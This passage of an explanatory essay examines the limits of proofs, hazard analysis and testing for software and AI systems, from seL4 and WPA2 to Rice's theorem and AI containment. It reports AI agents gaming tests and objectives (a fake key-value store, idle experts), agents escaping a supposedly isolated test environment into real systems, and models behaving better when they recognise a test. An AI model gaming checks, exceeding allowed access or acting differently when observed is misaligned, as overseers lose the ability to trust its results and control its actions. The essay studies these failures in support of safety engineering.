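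This is a stronger result than seL4's record, because outsiders did the testing and compared the verified compiler with unverified ones. But random tests can miss rare errors, and Csmith did not generate programs with text strings, fractional numbers or functions that call themselves. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) analyses where errors could still get in, such as the models of C and of the processor, and the way CompCert calls algorithms from outside the proof. Regehr, one of the Csmith team, wrote that people who want confidence in CompCert must either examine such details or compare its output with that of other compilers.

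### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Both seL4 and CompCert run on one computer. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified programs that keep copies of data on several computers. They found 16 bugs by reading the code and specifications, testing the programs with faulty networks and disks, and checking whether bugs from one system also occurred in the others.

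Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, a thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified program to the operating system and the network. The developers had assumed in their proofs that this layer behaved in a certain way, and it did not. Verdi's server, for example, was written as if each request would arrive from the network in one piece. When the network delivered a request in parts, the server crashed.

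A bug in Chapar shows how a false assumption can defeat a guarantee even when nothing crashes. Chapar was meant to ensure that nobody sees the effect of an event without being able to see its cause. Its algorithm was designed for a reliable network, but Chapar sent updates by a method that can lose or repeat them. Suppose Ann saves "no question yet" and then replaces it with a question. Ben reads the question and saves an answer. If the network then delivers Ann's first message a second time, the server applies it again and the question disappears, so Carol can read the answer but not the question.

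Two bugs concerned specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, so if the network repeated a message asking it to add one to a counter, the system could add two without violating the specification. The other three bugs were in the verification tools. Two of these could make a tool accept an incorrect program, for instance when someone had installed incompatible libraries. Such bugs reopen the evaluation gap, because a program can then appear to have been proved correct when it has not.

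But Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the computers keep their copies consistent, although they searched for more than eight months and looked for protocol bugs in particular. They did find many protocol bugs in reports on unverified systems, even mature ones. Protocols are notoriously difficult to get right, so the proofs had removed the errors that are hardest to avoid and left easier ones outside the protocols.

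The shim layers, specifications and auxiliary tools where the bugs occurred were also small, typically a few hundred lines each in systems of 20,000 to 54,000 lines. Engineers can therefore concentrate their testing there, and Fonseca and colleagues built tools that automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The three systems were research prototypes, and 16 bugs are too few to show how common each kind is in general.

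### A secure handshake with an insecure use

Fonseca's team found most of its bugs by looking at code that nobody had verified. But even when everything a proof covers is sound, people can mistakenly think it proves more than it does. This happened with WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks for over a decade. When a device joins a network, it and the router exchange four messages to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2005, researchers proved that this exchange keeps the key secret and confirms each side's identity to the other.

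In 2017 the security researchers Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens announced an attack that let someone nearby read data the encryption was meant to protect. The attack exploited the way devices handled the key once they had it. The properties in the proof did not cover this, so the attack did not contradict the proof. Users needed their data to stay private, which takes more than a secret key. Manufacturers corrected the problem with software updates, and anyone could now add the missing property to the specification. But in the twelve years before the attack was announced, the proof may have given people a reason not to look for such problems.

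### An old dispute about program proofs

Computer scientists were arguing about the value of program proofs long before any of these systems existed. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis said that mathematicians believe a theorem because other mathematicians have read its proof, discussed it, simplified it and used the result in their own work, which exposes mistakes. They thought a program's correctness proof was too long and tedious for anyone to treat this way, so nobody would have the same reason to believe it. Edsger Dijkstra, a pioneer of program proofs, called an early version of their paper "a political pamphlet from the middle ages".

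They were right that people would not read the proofs. Few people would study 3,500 pages about seL4, and nobody reads the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples. But a machine can check every step, and the part of the checker that people have to trust can be small. The seL4 project advises anyone worried about its proof to worry about the assumptions instead, because they are much more likely to cause trouble. Fonseca's findings mostly support this advice, though they also show that verification tools can fail.

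The argument of De Millo and his colleagues applies better to specifications, which no machine can check against what people want. Klein and colleagues accept that a cynic could say their proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They reply that the specification is shorter and uses simpler concepts, so it is easier to examine. The specification is also the part of seL4 that benefits most from being read, discussed and used.

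The computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith described the model gap in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). He argued that a proof of correctness connects a program to a model, but nothing comparable connects the model to the world. His example was an American early-warning station in Greenland that reported a Soviet missile attack in 1960 when its radar had actually detected the rising moon. The designers had not thought about radar echoes from the moon. A proof that the program correctly identified missiles in a model without a moon would not have prevented the false alarm.

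The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He distinguished an algorithm, an abstract structure, from a program running on a machine, which has physical causes and effects. He argued that we can prove what follows from an algorithm's definition, but can learn what a machine will do only by observation, which never gives certainty. Several computer scientists wrote angry replies, and some complained that he was attacking a claim people in the field did not make.

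Fetzer's distinction is correct, and the seL4 project now makes much the same point about its own proofs. A proof that a program is correct does not show that the machine running it cannot fail. Verifying programs is still useful. The 144 defects that Klein and colleagues found would have had physical effects on real machines, and removing them made those machines more reliable, even though nobody had proved anything about the hardware.

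### Can anyone prove that the gaps are closed?

Krentsel and colleagues make this old concern more definite. They claim that in an open and changing world, nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed, and they give a separate argument for each.

To certify that the requirement gap is closed, someone would have to show that the written requirements allow exactly the behaviour that the responsible people would accept in every relevant situation. Those people cannot list everything they want. They often recognise bad behaviour more easily than they can state a rule against it, and they change their minds as they use a system. A company may not realise that it wants a human to approve large refunds until an AI agent has paid one of more than a thousand dollars. A computer program that predicts people's judgements would not solve the problem, because two such programs can make the same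 predictions for every past case but different ones for the next.

Reasoning inside the model cannot show that the model gap is closed, because the gap concerns what the model leaves out. Engineers can add detail, but then they must ask what the larger model leaves out. They could instead test the system in the real world, but some conditions are too rare, expensive or dangerous to test, and others do not exist yet. The world also changes, sometimes because people start using the system.

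Krentsel and colleagues make an exception for bounded settings. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers and keeps the last 8 bits of the result, for example, has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs. If the only requirement is the right answer for each pair, the specification can state it completely. If the circuit also follows fixed logical rules, the model can represent every case, and both gaps can be closed, but only for the property of giving right answers. The circuit might still overheat or run too slowly, and a guarantee about either would need a larger specification and model. In pure mathematics the model gap practically disappears, but people can still translate an informal question into the wrong formal statement.

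The argument is a convincing case against certainty, but it allows a great deal of justified confidence. A model only has to allow for everything that could affect the property in question, not match the world in every detail. The controller that keeps fifty machines within their power limit relies on just one fact about each machine, the most power it can draw, and engineers can install a fuse to enforce that maximum. They still have to rely on the fuse, but testing a fuse is much easier than predicting fifty machines. Engineers can therefore close part of a model gap by changing the world to fit the model.

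The argument also doesn't show that testing is better than proof. Testers also need to decide what counts as a failure and which conditions to try, so they face both gaps as well as the evaluation gap. Krentsel and colleagues accept this. Their title means only that use can reveal failures that earlier checks missed, not that successful use proves a system correct. They want engineers to release systems gradually, watch them, and correct the requirements and the model when something goes wrong. This is good advice for a database, but it is much less reassuring when facing the kind of adversary Tegmark and Omohundro describe, if the first failure could be a catastrophe.

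### When AI writes the software

Krentsel and colleagues wrote mainly about AI agents that write code, because these agents search for solutions much faster than people do and often lack the background knowledge that would stop a person from using a loophole. In one case, an AI system tried to speed up a program that stores values and returns them on request. The reported speed was about six times the original, and the new program passed every correctness test, but it did not store the values. A formula generated the test values from a single starting number, so the new program saved that number and recalculated the values when asked.

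The requirements did not say that a store must keep whatever its users give it, because nobody had thought it necessary to write this down. The test values were also predictable, unlike those of real users. Krentsel and colleagues count the first as a requirement gap and the second as a model gap. The case is partly an argument for proof, because the program had been tested but not proved correct. An obvious formal specification is that a request always returns the last value saved under the requested name, whatever that value is, and a program that used the trick could not have been proved to meet it.

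In another of their cases, by contrast, a valid proof would have been no help. Some AI models contain many smaller networks, called experts, and need to divide the work evenly among them. An AI system that was asked to improve this division raised its score by giving some experts no work. Its solution exploited the objective as people had written it, so a proof would only have confirmed that the solution met that objective. Someone had to notice that the objective should also require every expert to take part.

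Agents can also invent facts about their surroundings, for example by writing code that relies on a software package that does not exist. Attackers have registered the names of such packages in advance, so that programs download the attackers' packages instead. A proof about the code might include the package as an assumption. The problem would be caught only if someone had to supply evidence for that assumption.

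A company might respond by using more AI agents to review the code. This would catch many ordinary mistakes, but reviewers who work from the same requirements and model can all overlook the same omission. Such an omission can be serious. In July 2026, AI agents taking cybersecurity tests got into the real computer systems of several organisations. The testers had wrongly assumed that the test environment was isolated. Checking the network connection would have revealed the error, which could not be found by reasoning from that assumption.

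## Can every way of failing be listed or tested in advance?

Engineers in dangerous industries have methods for listing what could go wrong with a system before anyone uses it, and they run tests to catch failures missing from the list. These methods and tests are meant to avoid relying on someone noticing an omission by chance. If the list could be complete, a proof could in principle deal with every item, and people would not need to learn from experience how a complex system fails.

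### Three ways to list hazards

In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), a team takes each part of a system, or each step of a procedure, and writes down how it could fail and what would happen next. The motor of a syringe pump, for example, might stop, run too fast or turn backwards. The team usually scores each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe, how likely and how hard to detect it is. It then multiplies the three scores and deals with the highest products first.

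*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) explains why this multiplication is hard to justify. The scores only rank failures, so a severity of 8 is not twice as bad as a severity of 4. A failure that scores 3 for severity, 8 for probability and 8 for detection comes to 192, and so does one that scores 8, 3 and 8. If both severity scores go up by one point, the first total rises to 256 and the second only to 216, so the team would put the less severe failure first.

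In a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team looks for deviations from what the designers intended. The team goes through a plant's drawings and combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with the purpose of each pipe. For a cooling pipe, "no flow" prompts the team to ask what could block the pipe and what would then overheat. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues, in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, say the method covers the possible deviations very fully, but that a team can consider the right deviation and still miss a cause or a consequence. They surveyed ten offshore operators and found that nearly all had altered the standard procedure. They also concluded that some paid too little attention to start-up, shutdown and maintenance, which are likely to be more dangerous than normal running.

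*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) is Leveson's method, based on STAMP, her model of accidents. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as a patient's death, and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They draw a diagram of who or what controls what, check when each instruction could be unsafe, and look for reasons someone might give it anyway. For example, an instruction to start a syringe pump is unsafe if the pharmacy has supplied the drug at double strength and the nurse has not been told. The pump has no fault, so a team that lists only broken parts would probably miss this hazard. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that the assumptions about accident causes on which HAZOP and fault trees rely are no longer complete.

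### How much do the lists miss?

Nobody has a complete list of hazards to check a team's work against, so researchers compare lists with one another or with incidents that have already happened. Shebl and colleagues compared lists from two teams at hospitals in the same English health trust. Both teams had used FMEA to list the ways treatment with two antibiotics could go wrong. Each team listed 50 failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists.

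The researchers then looked at 22 relevant incidents that hospital staff had reported over three years. The teams' lists included the type of failure involved in 13 of them. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported failure, and two were prescriptions for giving the drug by the wrong route. The sample is small and includes only what staff noticed and reported, but the teams still overlooked an ordinary mistake that their colleagues had reported repeatedly.

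*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two methods at a London service for patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Five staff members used a version of FMEA for health care and found 72 risks in a six-hour session. Five others used a structured brainstorming method and found 61 in two hours. Fewer than half of the risks on each list appeared on the other.

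Potts and colleagues used this overlap to estimate the total number of risks, the way ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. If ecologists mark 100 fish and later find marks on a tenth of a new catch, the lake probably holds about 1,000. In the warfarin service, the FMEA group found 37% of the risks on the brainstorming group's list, counting partial matches as half. If it also found 37% of all risks, its 72 risks would imply a total of about 195. Potts and colleagues used a slightly more refined formula and got 190. The two groups found about 110 different risks between them, so roughly 80 would have been missing from both lists.

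The true number may be higher, because the calculation assumes that a risk found by one group is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Both groups probably notice the obvious risks, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Both groups also largely missed poor communication with other health services, which earlier investigations had identified as a key problem. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the service takes blood samples.

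One reason was that both groups worked from the same diagram of the service's tasks, which covered only what the service controlled. The FMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but left this out of its results because it didn't fit the procedure. A team can therefore follow a method carefully and still repeat the omissions in the description it starts from, so the model gap can arise before anyone attempts a proof.

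STPA may do somewhat better. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students apply fault trees, FMEA and STPA to the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and TCAS, the collision-avoidance system involved at Überlingen. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner then sorted the students' safety requirements into types, such as those dealing with missing feedback. On average, STPA covered 70% of the types that the three methods together found, compared with 60% for FMEA and 30% for fault trees. It also took the longest, at 116 minutes, compared with 94 and 88 for the other two.

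STPA's lead over FMEA is modest, and the experiment may have favoured STPA because some of the types came from Leveson's own classification. The 70% is also a share of only what the students found, and they may have missed a lot. Taylor, in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, sets analysts the more attainable standard of knowing which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated.

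### STPA at a frontier AI company

Researchers have recently started to use STPA on the companies that develop the most capable AI models. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied it to a published sketch of how a developer might argue that its controls on an AI model are adequate. He found that STPA can identify causes of harm that a less structured analysis may miss. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) highlights instructions with the wrong timing or duration. These could be especially hard to handle because AI systems can act much faster than the people who control them.

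*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines an imaginary company whose programmers use an AI agent to write code, with safeguards based on documents that real AI companies have published. One hazard it identifies is that the safeguards may not match what the AI model can do. For instance, even if no component fails, the safety staff may shut the agent down too late because a warning waits in a queue or the company takes too long to decide.

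Carlucci and colleagues also used two related methods. The first checked published safety frameworks for missing responsibilities. They found a named authority that could expand the use of an AI model, but none that could restrict it. Companies may have such a person without saying so publicly. The second traced how ordinary work can gradually weaken good controls. An agent's code, tests and documentation become part of what reviewers use to judge its later work, so a bias in the agent's work can get into the tests that should catch it.

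Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would probably draw a different diagram and find different hazards. An AI model suggested some of their scenarios, and they present the results as candidates rather than a complete list. They had no operating data from a real company, so they could not check which hazards occur in practice. Their method for studying ordinary work also assumes that everyone is doing their best, so it does not cover an AI agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

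Others have extended STPA to cover more of an AI system. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) adds the development process and the detailed functions of the machine-learning component, and reports hazards that ordinary STPA missed. The method's developers made this comparison themselves, and they concede that the extended method is more complex and takes longer. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to the AI tools that help people analyse hazards. One hazard it describes is a tool emailing a safety report before anyone has resolved the errors in it. Analysts have found more hazards with each wider diagram, and they still have no way to tell when a diagram is wide enough.

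### Proposing a method and trying to refute it

The case for reasoning in advance is stronger when the aim is to reject a bad design, because this takes only one convincing counterexample rather than a complete list of failures. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021, made this the basis of his research on *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. One researcher proposes a training method. Another tries to describe any plausible way it could produce a dangerous AI system, without having to show that this is likely. The first then revises the proposal, and they repeat the process, hoping to reach a method for which nobody can find a counterexample.

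Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu demonstrated the practice in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond while people watch through a camera. Thieves take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI system may know what has happened, but the people see nothing wrong. The researchers asked whether training could make the system answer truthfully when people ask if the diamond is still there.

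The obvious proposal is to train the system on questions that people can already answer. The counterexample is a system that learns to say whatever a person watching the camera would believe. It gives the same answers in training as an honest system, so training does not favor the honest one. When the thieves use the picture, this system says the diamond is safe. The report considers a series of more elaborate proposals and finds a counterexample to each. In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for new ideas. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but none solved the problem in every case.

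The researchers found a weakness in a whole family of training methods through whiteboard reasoning alone, before any AI system was capable enough for the weakness to be dangerous. Hendrycks and Woodside rejected the plan of thinking until a solution has no holes. This example shows that thinking can find holes, but it is much worse at showing that none are left. If critics can't find a flaw in a proposal, it may be safe, or they may not have been clever enough to find one. Whiteboard reasoning can also lead researchers to reject methods that would work well, because a failure only has to be conceivable to count against a method.

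ARC's later work moved closer to mathematics. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Xu looked for a kind of argument weaker than a proof but easier to find. Such an argument treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection, which is then used to correct the estimate, as with the two lapses at the Utrecht fish doorbell. ARC hopes to use similar arguments to estimate how often a neural network will do something too rare to appear in tests.

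Christiano left in 2024 to work on AI safety for the US government. By late 2025 ARC had narrowed its goal to estimating a network's average output from its internal structure. The estimate was meant to be more accurate than one made by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation. ARC's results at that point were for very simple networks. ARC also started a team to test AI models, and that team became the independent organisation METR in 2023.

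### How long must a system run without failing?

Tests can reveal failures that nobody listed, but a system that passes them may still fail later. Suppose a system has a probability *p* of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, testers who have seen no failures rule out any value of *p* that would have given the system less than a 5% chance of doing so well. The limit is where

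(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the 95% upper bound is *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A system that passes 300 trials without a failure probably fails less than once in 100 trials.

The 3/*n* rule also works when *n* counts hours or years of operation. Rushton and colleagues warn that about fifteen years of satisfactory running is not enough evidence that an offshore plant's emergency shutdown devices are adequate. Fifteen years without a failure would exclude only failure rates above 3/15 per year, or one every five years.

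Commercial aviation has a much stricter target. Designers aim to keep the probability of a catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour, according to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026). To show this by testing alone, they would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand identical systems at once would still take 340 years. If they changed the software during that time, they would, strictly speaking, have to start again.

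Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the rule to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than this, a company would need to drive them about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

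Engineers have looked for ways around this arithmetic, such as having several teams write the same program separately and using the output that most versions agree on. If each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours, and they fail independently, two will fail in the same hour only about three times in 100 million hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and experiments have found that separately written versions fail together more often than independence predicts. Ricky Butler and George Finelli pointed out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that engineers would have to show how rarely the versions fail together, which would take as much testing as they had hoped to avoid.

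Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If a person starts with no strong opinion about a program and watches it run for *t* hours without failing, they should put the probability that it will run for another *s* hours without failing at roughly *t*/(*t* + *s*). After a year without failure, the chance of a second such year is about 50%, and the chance of another hundred is about 1%. To be confident of a billion hours after a short test, the person must have had good reasons for confidence before the test.

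A proof could supply such reasons, so these results support formal verification as well as show the limits of testing. But the proof depends on assumptions about hardware and people, and testing can't show that those assumptions fail less than once in a billion hours either.

### Failures that need only a few factors

The 3/*n* rule doesn't use any knowledge of how a system works inside. Engineers can often do better if they know how similar systems fail. Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology studied failure reports for medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. For each failure, they counted how many settings or inputs had to combine to trigger it. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), by Kuhn, Dolores Wallace and Albert Gallo, reported that one or two settings or inputs were enough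 to trigger most failures, and no failure needed more than six.

If that pattern holds, testers do not have to try every combination. Suppose a program has 20 settings with 10 possible values each. Testing all 10²⁰ combinations at one per second would take about three trillion years. But there are only 1.14 million three-way combinations, because there are 1,140 ways to choose three settings and 1,000 combinations of values for each choice.

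A single test gives all 20 settings a value, so it covers 1,140 three-way combinations at once. Covering every three-way combination takes at least 1,000 tests, because any three settings have 1,000 possible combinations of values and each test tries only one of them. About 14,000 tests with random values would leave, on average, fewer than one three-way combination untried. At one test a second, these would take less than four hours. This technique, *combinatorial testing*, is strong evidence that testing can be useful even when the number of possible cases is huge. That number matters less than how many factors must combine to cause a failure.

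Testers still have to list which factors to vary and which values to try. A table of settings would have left out the unlucky timing behind the AWS outage unless someone had thought to include it. The failure reports also cover only failures that people had found, and a failure that needs ten factors might stay hidden for years. Such failures matter little as accidents because they rarely happen by chance, but they matter more when an adversary can deliberately look for unusual combinations.

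### Why AI strains both methods

A language model's inputs can't be described by a table of 20 settings. A message of 20 words, each from a vocabulary of 10,000, can take 10⁸⁰ forms, most of them nonsense. Covering every combination of words in any three positions would take at least a trillion messages, and there is no good reason to think that every failure depends on three words or fewer. Real conversations can also run to many thousands of words. Navaie concludes that no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance about a general-purpose AI system. He still considers testing useful, and compares it to clinical trials, which make claims about medicines more reliable even though they can't cover every patient.

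Under the 3/*n* rule, an AI model with many users also needs more testing, because even a low failure rate can produce many failures. Suppose a company tests a model in 300,000 conversations and sees no dangerous answers. The upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers is then one in 100,000 conversations. If people hold ten million conversations a day, the test result is compatible with 100 dangerous answers every day.

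Even this bound applies only if the test conversations resemble the real ones, and people keep finding new uses for AI models. If 1% of conversations are soon of a kind the tests didn't include, we can learn almost nothing about that 1% from the results. Lists of hazards go out of date for the same reason. An analyst can list a syringe pump's purposes, but a general-purpose AI model has no fixed set of them. Carlucci and colleagues also describe how a company can upgrade its AI model overnight while its monitoring remains calibrated to the old one.

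The rule also assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Bronson Schoen and colleagues found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) that AI models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, when they were aware of being tested. A syringe pump can't recognise a test. If an AI model behaves well because it has recognised one, a million more tests of the same kind add very little evidence. Navaie notes that a pass may even be a sign of deception. Testers can make their tests more realistic, but they then have to show that the AI model can't distinguish them from real use. A proof that covered every possible input would avoid this particular problem, because it would hold whether or not the AI model recognised a test.

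## What can be proved about an AI system itself?

Several researchers have argued that nobody can prove that a sufficiently advanced AI behaves safely on every input. They rely on theorems about the limits of computation, most of which are based on the problem of determining whether a program will stop.

### Rice's theorem

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a program, H, existed, someone could use it to write another program, G. G would take the code of any program and use H to predict whether that program would stop when given its own code. G would then do the opposite, running for ever if H predicted stopping and stopping if H predicted running for ever. If G were given its own code, H's prediction about G would therefore be wrong, so H cannot exist.

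In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to every property that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property. Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it is longer than a hundred lines, which is easy to check.

The proof turns any question about stopping into a question about the property. Suppose the property is "opens the safe", and let Q be a program that opens it. For any program T and input I, we can write a new program that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then runs Q. If T stops, the new program opens the safe; otherwise it never reaches Q, and the safe stays shut. A procedure that could always predict whether a program opens the safe could therefore also predict whether any T stops on any I, which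 Turing showed is impossible. The same construction works for other properties, with a different Q.

Rice's theorem rules out any single procedure that judges every program correctly, but it does not rule out proofs about particular programs. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge made this point in 2021 in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is entirely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

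A checker can also avoid mistakes by giving no verdict on some programs. If it approves only programs it can prove safe, it will never approve a dangerous one. Rice's theorem implies only that it will also fail to approve some safe programs.

### From arbitrary programs to AI

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply Rice's argument to an AI far more intelligent than any human. They ask whether any procedure can predict if a program will harm people when given the state of the world as input. Their counterexample runs an arbitrary program and then does something harmful, so it causes harm exactly when the first program stops. To extend this to a superintelligence, they assume that such a machine can simulate any program on any input that program accepts. They conclude that total containment is impossible and that people will at best have to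 accept a small but nonzero error rate.

CSER replies that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, because the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary. The reply could go further, because even a machine that can run any program may be provably unable to do certain things. The seL4 kernel runs whatever programs its users install, yet it is proved to limit which memory they can reach. Similarly, if a computer has no connection to a safe's lock, we can know that its programs won't open the safe without predicting what they will do. Errors are not inevitable either, since a checker can return no answer.

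Alfonseca and colleagues make a stronger argument when they say that formal verification has worked only for restricted programs and inputs. People want a superintelligence to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, which would require broad information and real influence. Taking away every dangerous ability might make it useless for these purposes.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper can approve a program only with a certificate, which is finite evidence that a machine can check. Programs may run for any length of time. If the rule is "never open the safe", the gatekeeper can confirm any violation by running the program until the safe opens. But no finite rulebook can provide certificates for all the safe programs and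 none of the unsafe ones.

A rule that a program must eventually answer every request is even harder to check, because the gatekeeper cannot reliably confirm violations either. A program may ignore a request after answering a thousand others, but it may also still answer one that it has left unanswered for a year.

One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a short program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Mathematicians have found none below 4 × 10¹⁸, but they have not proved the conjecture, so nobody can yet certify the program.

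Pérez-Acle also shows how to take any rulebook that makes no mistakes and construct a safe program that it fails to certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A certificate would therefore make the program unsafe, so a rulebook that makes no mistakes never contains one. The program searches forever and never opens the safe.

A time limit makes the question decidable, because the gatekeeper can run each program in isolation until the time is up. But a checker that is always right must sometimes take about as long as running the program, because a program can run a fast checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts.

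Pérez-Acle simulated 2.2 million random programs and found that such cases are rare unless somebody constructs them. This is not very reassuring against the adversary Tegmark and Omohundro fear, a malicious AI that could construct them on purpose. But a gatekeeper can still be safe if it refuses every program without a certificate. Whoever wants a program to run then has to supply the evidence, as with proof-carrying code. The theorem does limit the usefulness of such a gatekeeper, which will refuse some safe programs.

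People who know that the rulebook is correct have just proved the self-searching program safe, which the rulebook cannot do. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, make a theorem out of this difference, using three definitions:

- A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer.
- It is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe.
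- It is an *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

A mathematical proof shows that no AI system can be truthful, be trusted to be truthful, and solve every problem that people can solve. The simplest example is a program that gives the AI system the program's own code and asks whether the program always stops. If the system answers that it does, the program runs for ever. Otherwise the program stops at once. A truthful system can never answer that the program always stops, because that answer would be false. People who trust the system can therefore work out that the program does stop, so they can solve a problem that the system cannot.

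The result depends heavily on these definitions. "Safe" here means truthful, so the theorem does not cover whether the system harms anyone. The people can also assume that the system is truthful, a premise the system was not given. A second AI system with that premise could solve the puzzle, though someone could then write a similar program about the second system. Under the definition of AGI used here, a system that fails to solve a single puzzle does not qualify, even if it outperforms people at everything else. Panigrahy and Sharan say that looser definitions may be compatible with one another and still be useful in practice.

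### Building systems that stop

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that nobody can check arbitrary AI systems and propose building systems from parts with proven properties instead. Their preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), first considers whether a system will stop running. Each layer of an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a network with a finite number of layers always stops. A chatbot that writes until it produces an end marker might never stop, but limiting the length of its answers ensures that it does. An agent that calls the chatbot repeatedly needs its own limit.

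If a system is certain to stop, someone could in principle try every input. An input of *L* bits has 2ᴸ possible values. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with 8 bits each has 6,272 bits, so the number of possible images has 1,889 digits.

Melo and colleagues therefore suggest filtering the network's outputs. A second program, the *judge*, checks each output, and if the judge rejects it, the system replaces it with a fixed one that the judge is known to accept. The combined system never produces anything the judge rejects, and we can prove this without knowing anything about the network.

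Melo and colleagues acknowledge that writing the judge is the hard part. They also say that making a system stop only makes its alignment with human values decidable, and does not align it. A judge that checks outputs one at a time can also miss their combined effect. If it approves any payment under $1,000, an agent can still make a thousand such payments. So the machines Melo and colleagues describe "resolve" the undecidability only in a narrow sense.

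Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that their method covers only one fixed system in one finite environment. He agrees that such a case is decidable, though checking it may take impossibly long, but he wants a guarantee for every finite environment the system might run in. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. Like Rice's theorem, this rules out a single procedure for all statements but leaves individual proofs possible. For example, the earlier proof that a controller keeps fifty machines within their power limit also works for five machines or five million.

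Gumbau Mezquita also considers an AI that rewrites its own code. He proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the next rewrite will leave its safety unchanged. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe. It assumes that a program that never produces an output is unsafe. This assumption suits a rule that the AI must answer requests but not a rule that forbids something, although a similar argument would cover rules of that kind. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

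That conclusion is too strong for a system designed with proof in mind. Suppose an AI can replace its code only with code that comes with a proof that the new code is safe and keeps the same rule and the same proof checker. If the first version is safe, every later version is too, by the same kind of induction that showed a counter would always be even. Gumbau Mezquita counts proof-carrying code among the methods that sacrifice generality, speed or exactness. Here the system could still change, but it would have to give up safe improvements that nobody can prove safe, which may be a serious loss.

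He also argues that any supervisor able to audit a general AI must be equally general, and so would need a supervisor itself. This does not apply if the supervised AI has to supply a proof, because a much simpler program can check the proof, as in Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme.

### Does every safe system have a proof of its safety?

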